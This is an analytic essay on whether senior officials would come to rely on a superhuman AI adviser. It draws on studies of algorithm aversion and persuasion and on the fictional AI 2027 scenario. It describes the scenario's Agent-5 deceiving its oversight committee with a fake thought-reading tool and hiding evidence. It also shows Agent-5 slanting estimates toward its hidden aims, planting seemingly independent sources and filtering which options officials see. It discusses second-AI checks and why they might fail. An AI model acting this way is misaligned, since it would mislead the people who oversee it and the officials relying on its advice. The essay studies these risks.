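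Definitions vary so much that researchers can describe the same behaviour as aversion or as good judgment. In the bike rental experiment, 68 of the 280 participants predicted more accurately than the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues point out that a measure of how far people departed from the model's predictions would have counted these improvements as aversion. Research on automation bias has a similar problem. Lyell and Coiera found large discrepancies in how studies reported the bias, and few studies tested whether people made significantly more errors than a control group.

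Researchers can know the correct answer to every case and still misjudge whether a professional relied too little on an algorithm. Suppose a system is right in 60% of cases of a certain kind, and a doctor who is right in 80% of them rejects its advice. If the system turns out to have been right in one case, a researcher who scores that case alone will record under-reliance, although the doctor followed a sensible policy.

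## Would senior officials come to rely on a superhuman AI adviser?

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), American officials go from first using an AI adviser to accepting nearly all of its recommendations in about six months. This ending begins when a committee votes 6–4 to keep using an AI system that may be working against its makers, because the United States could lose its lead over China if it paused. The scenario describes month by month how AI might develop, and Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their best guess.

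### Agent-5's advice in *AI 2027*

Agent-5 is an AI system that OpenBrain, a fictional American company, starts using in November 2027. Its 400,000 copies share one memory. It far surpasses the best humans at AI research and can quickly teach itself to outdo top experts in other fields. Its hidden aim is to make the world safe for Agent-4, the AI that designed it.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-5 first wins over OpenBrain's Oversight Committee, made up of company leaders and government representatives. It ensures that no evidence appears that would make the committee stop the project, and it quickly produces evidence that encourages trust. A footnote gives the example of a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which passes every test but falsely reports that the thoughts are harmless. The committee is easy to persuade because it had already decided that things were probably fine, and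 nothing bad has happened since.

In the fictional scenario "AI 2027", Cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk directly to a superhuman AI called Agent-5 by December 2027, and almost all of them do so for hours every day. They see it as the best employee they have ever had, better than any human at explaining complicated issues and better than they are at finding ways to achieve their goals. Rivals who use it outperform those who refuse. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, but "authorities almost always accept its recommendations".

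Kokotajlo and colleagues aren't sure that even a superintelligent AI could talk a typical person into anything, so in their story Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying and office politics extremely well. They think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

About 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a possible future, informed the scenario, but they are weak evidence about whether officials would rely on an AI adviser. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, whose writer has run such exercises, explains that participants have to decide how persuasive the AI is. Their response to its advice then depends on that assumption.

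### Arguments for fast and slow reliance

The argument that officials would soon defer to such an adviser has five main premises:

1. The advice is visibly better than anyone else's.
2. Officials are overloaded and cannot check it.
3. Their rivals are using it.
4. Following it gives them cover if something goes wrong.
5. The adviser argues its case well.

(Cover is not part of the scenario, but the research on bail judges suggests that it could matter.)

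The argument for slow or partial reliance also has five:

1. Experts discount advice, whoever gives it.
2. High stakes make people more cautious.
3. One visible error can cost an adviser a lot of trust.
4. Officials have goals other than accuracy, such as re-election.
5. Staff stand between the adviser and the official.

A commenter on the persuasion essay compares AI advisers to human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field. Politicians sometimes trust these advisers too much or too little, but democracies have survived it. The essay's writer replies that a human adviser could influence only a few decision-makers, who still mostly judged the advice for themselves. An AI could advise many officials at once and also summarise the documents they would use to check its advice. Their disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the commenter accepts that officials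 would be strongly tempted to defer to an AI as capable as Agent-5, though because of its competence rather than its persuasiveness.

### The cost of discounting a much better adviser

Suppose an official and an adviser both estimate the cost of a programme. The official's error has a standard deviation of $10 billion and the adviser's $1 billion, so the error variances are 100 and 1. By the formula for the best weight on advice,

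**w\* = 100 / (100 + 1) = 0.99**

An official who gives the advice a weight of 0.3, which is about what people usually give, is left with a typical error, in billions, of

**√(0.7² × 100 + 0.3² × 1) = √49.09 ≈ 7.0**

An official who copies the adviser has a typical error of 1.0. Combining the adviser's estimate with the official's own at the ideal weight reduces the error only to 0.995, so the official's judgment adds almost nothing. Giving the adviser's estimate a weight of 0.3 reduces accuracy only slightly when the adviser and the official are equally good. With a superhuman adviser, that weight makes the error seven times larger than it needs to be, and a rival who defers to the adviser would have a large advantage.

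The formula assumes that the adviser's errors are unintentional and independent of the official's. Agent-5 violates that assumption by adjusting its advice to suit its own aims. Suppose it shifts its estimate by $20 billion in its favor on certain matters. An official who defers to it is then off by about $20 billion, twice as much as one who ignores the advice. The best weight for the advice on those matters falls to 0.2, so the usual weight of 0.3 is nearly ideal.

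The official doesn't know which matters those are, and the adviser's record may not help. If Agent-5 distorts 2 estimates in every 100, the typical error across all 100 is 3.0 for an official who defers and 7.1 for one who gives the advice a weight of 0.3. Based on the whole record, the advice would still deserve a weight of about 0.92. A good record is therefore a sound reason to rely on an honest adviser, but it does little to protect officials from one that misleads them only when it matters most.

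### Would officials notice and use better advice?

People rely more on better advice, but not by as much as they should. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters followed the more accurate systems more often, but even the near-perfect one closed slightly less than half the gap between their unaided accuracy and a perfect score. The Pakistani doctors who had trained with language models made better use of their adviser, but they too did worse than the model alone. Neither result suggests that better advice alone would make officials accept almost all of it.

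Officials would also have to notice that the advice was better. The effects of a treaty may take years to appear, and nobody finds out what a different treaty would have done. The persuasion essay describes a politician who dismisses an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, sees the state spend $40 million on emergency repairs and learns to listen. Officials who used an adviser for hours a day would have many smaller chances to check it, for example by seeing whether it predicted a vote correctly. If it did well, they might assume that it was just as good, and just as honest, on questions they could not check.

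A heavy workload would encourage reliance if accepting the advice took less effort than rejecting it. Radiologists in two hospital departments stopped using AI findings that were hard to reconcile with their own, whereas officers in Gaza reportedly approved AI-recommended targets in about 20 seconds each. An official who only has to sign a decision the AI has drafted is in a position more like the officers'.

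It is less clear what officials would do with advice they could not understand. Hill and Blair (2025) argue in *Alien Oracles* that the most original military advice from AI will also be the hardest for commanders to understand. They compare it to General Ulysses Grant's 1863 plan to cut loose from his supply lines and attack Vicksburg. General William Sherman thought the plan reckless but carried out his part, and the plan worked. However, Sherman was under orders and already trusted Grant, whereas a new AI adviser would have no authority over an official and would have to earn trust.

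Hill and Blair also cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a crisis over Taiwan, in which leaders slowed down to question the logic behind the AI's recommendations. This is some evidence that officials don't simply approve what they can't follow. But pressure from colleagues could push them to accept the advice. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, expect AI to affect groupthink as well as the speed of decisions. If an adviser had already convinced most of the people in the room, anyone who still had doubts would have to argue with their colleagues as well as the AI.

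### Pressure from rivals, and protection from blame

Competition could make officials use an AI they don't particularly trust. The war-college officers whom Lushenko surveyed did not clearly trust military AI more when China or Russia also had it. But Hill and Blair point out that a commander who rejects advice that seems strange may lose to an enemy who accepts such advice. In the short summary of *AI 2027*, the government deploys the AI among policymakers because of the race with China and the AI's performance on tests.

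The scenario claims that rivals would outcompete officials who refuse to use the adviser, but this is less convincing over a period as short as six months. A president can replace a Cabinet secretary quickly, but a senator with four years left in office can ignore Agent-5 for the whole period. Competition also mainly hurts people who don't use the adviser at all. Someone who consults it every day and overrules it one time in five may keep most of the benefit.

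Cover from blame probably has a modest effect. Kentucky's recommendation changed only a small share of borderline bail decisions, and judges later gradually returned to their old habits. Officials in the scenario would have better cover than a politician who consults a commercial chatbot, because a joint government committee has approved Agent-5 and their colleagues all use it. That might protect them within the government, but the backlash against Sweden's prime minister suggests that it would protect them less from voters' criticism.

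### An adviser that argues well

There is better evidence that AI can out-argue people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), members of the public discussed British policy by text with either an AI or a human who was trying to change their minds. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

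The AI's advantage came mainly from supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. A minister could remove some of this advantage by accepting only one-page briefings, but not if they talked to the AI for hours. The AI's lead over the humans was only slightly smaller among people who knew relatively much about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points).

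Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money. But *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), based on almost 18,000 responses, found no sign of a correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. An official might therefore find Agent-5 convincing and still vote with the party.

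Current AI advice can evidently change people's minds without flattering them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested AI advice with 1,500 people in 30 kinds of decision. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, although most of the experts surveyed had predicted otherwise. Making the AI more flattering weakened this effect, and participants did not prefer the more flattering version.

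### What might slow officials down

Advice discounting is the best-supported reason to expect officials to be slow to rely on a superhuman AI adviser, at least at first. The national security professionals gave little weight to advice from people or algorithms. Greater accuracy may not overcome this habit quickly. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants gave an algorithm that combined hundreds of estimates only a little more weight than a single person's guess. But they got no feedback, whereas officials would have months to see how the advice turned out.

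High stakes would probably do less to discourage reliance on an articulate adviser than on a simple targeting system. The Israeli personnel were more reluctant to approve strikes when the information came from an AI, but that difference disappeared when they saw more detail. Agent-5 could supply as much detail as anyone wanted. Officials would be safer only if they could check that detail against something Agent-5 had not produced.

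Seeing Agent-5 make a mistake could reduce officials' trust in it, as seeing algorithms err did for participants in experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, but officials would have to notice the mistake. Their best chance would be early on, because some humans remain better at niche skills for a short time while Agent-5 has only a few months of experience in most professions, according to a footnote in *AI 2027*. A trade negotiator might catch a mistake that a minister would miss. If people then saw no more mistakes for months, the research on complacency suggests that they would check Agent-5's advice less carefully.

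In the studies of managers and judges, many overrides happened because people had goals that the algorithm didn't account for, but this might matter less with Agent-5. Zara's pricing software maximised revenue even when managers wanted to clear their stock, whereas an official can tell a conversational adviser to find a policy that also helps an ally or pleases a particular state, and so has less need to overrule it.

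Staff could slow an official's reliance on the AI by forming their own views before consulting it. The persuasion essay describes what might happen if they did not. An AI tells a politician that a longtime adviser is disloyal. The chief of staff has noticed that the adviser seems absent, a think-tank report criticises the adviser's record, and voters send angry emails. The AI wrote or influenced most of these seemingly independent sources. In the arithmetic above, the official's estimate would no longer be independent of the AI's.

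### A second AI as a check

In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that officials could defend themselves against a persuasive AI by having another AI, slightly less capable but loyal to them, analyse its claims. Buterin thinks it might be enough to equip the main decision-makers, many of whom already consult several AIs. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replied that the AI 2027 scenario has no suitable second AI. No American rival has a system that is both trustworthy and nearly as capable, and American leaders would not trust a Chinese one.

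That reply depends on OpenBrain being well ahead. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same project, two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain. Officials could then at least ask the competitors' systems for a second opinion, although those systems might have hidden aims too.

Hill and Blair recommend a similar check for the military. Commanders would act on advice when several independently developed AIs agreed and investigate when they did not, much as artillery crews compare firing calculations made separately. Agreement is reassuring only if the systems are independent. Richard Hill, who wrote about briefings losing their caveats (and is not the Hill of *Alien Oracles*), points out that different systems may use the same data or frame a problem in the same way. A unanimous panel might also be harder to overrule than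 a single adviser. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an experiment on this question. People made 50 predictions with advice from a panel of AIs and reported whether they felt pressured by the panel.

### Choosing which options an official sees

An adviser can also influence a decision by choosing which options the official sees. Suppose a finance minister could respond to a bank failure in five ways. The AI presents three and recommends the first, but the minister chooses the second. A researcher would record that the minister overrode the AI, even though the AI had already ruled out two options that the minister never saw.

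Weight on advice can't measure this kind of influence, because it requires an estimate made before seeing the advice, and an official who asks an AI to explain the problem may never make one. Hill lists several ways AI can shape a decision before anyone makes a recommendation, including selecting evidence, summarising disagreements and proposing alternatives. Human staff do this too, but a minister usually hears from several people with different aims. If they all use the same AI, the minister may hear much the same selection of evidence from each.

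In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants play city managers who make forecasts with advice from AI systems or a human expert. One part of the experiment tests whether they will enter a code within a time limit to get advice from a personal AI. This separates seeking advice from using it, but the researchers choose the question and provide the background information, whereas officials often have to decide for themselves what the question is.

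In the comments under Kokotajlo's post, Tom Davidson proposes that OpenBrain's employees ask the AI for its 50 most promising ideas for defensive technology and separately ask human experts for theirs. A great idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubts that this check would work once leaders trusted the AI, because they could explain the omission as a reasonable difference of opinion. A ministry could still adapt the check for today's models by having staff list the options for a decision before anyone consults the AI. This would at least show how often the AI leaves out an option the staff consider important.

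### How far the evidence can be stretched

Most of the studies tested advisers that were modestly better than their users, on narrow tasks, for between a few minutes and a few months. The experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues took about 15 minutes, and the median persuasive conversation in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues lasted 14 minutes. An official who talked to Agent-5 for two hours a day would spend about 360 hours with it in six months, more than 1,500 times the length of that median conversation.

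Nobody knows whether reliance would keep rising steadily. Officials might find the advice excellent and stop checking it, or they might tire of it, as the self-rated experts seemed to when an AI advised them on every decision. Reliance could also rise suddenly if events became too complicated for officials to follow without help. The experiments can't show when that would happen, because their participants nearly always understood the question.

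The gap in ability between officials and a superhuman adviser would also differ in kind from the gaps in these experiments. The recruiters' best AI was nearly perfect at judging one skill, and the recruiters knew its accuracy because the researchers had the right answers. Nobody could give officials a similar figure for advice on war or the economy. MAI-DxO has a large advantage over doctors on difficult diagnoses, but the doctors in that study never saw its advice.

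The evidence makes it plausible that most senior officials would consult an adviser like Agent-5 regularly within months, since some already consult much weaker ones. There is less evidence that they would follow almost all of its advice when they initially disagreed. But *AI 2027* claims only that they almost always accept its recommendations, many of which could be things they would have done anyway. In Dane County, most of the court commissioners' decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation even when the commissioners had not seen it. An adviser that understood officials well could raise its acceptance rate further by recommending only what they were ready to accept.
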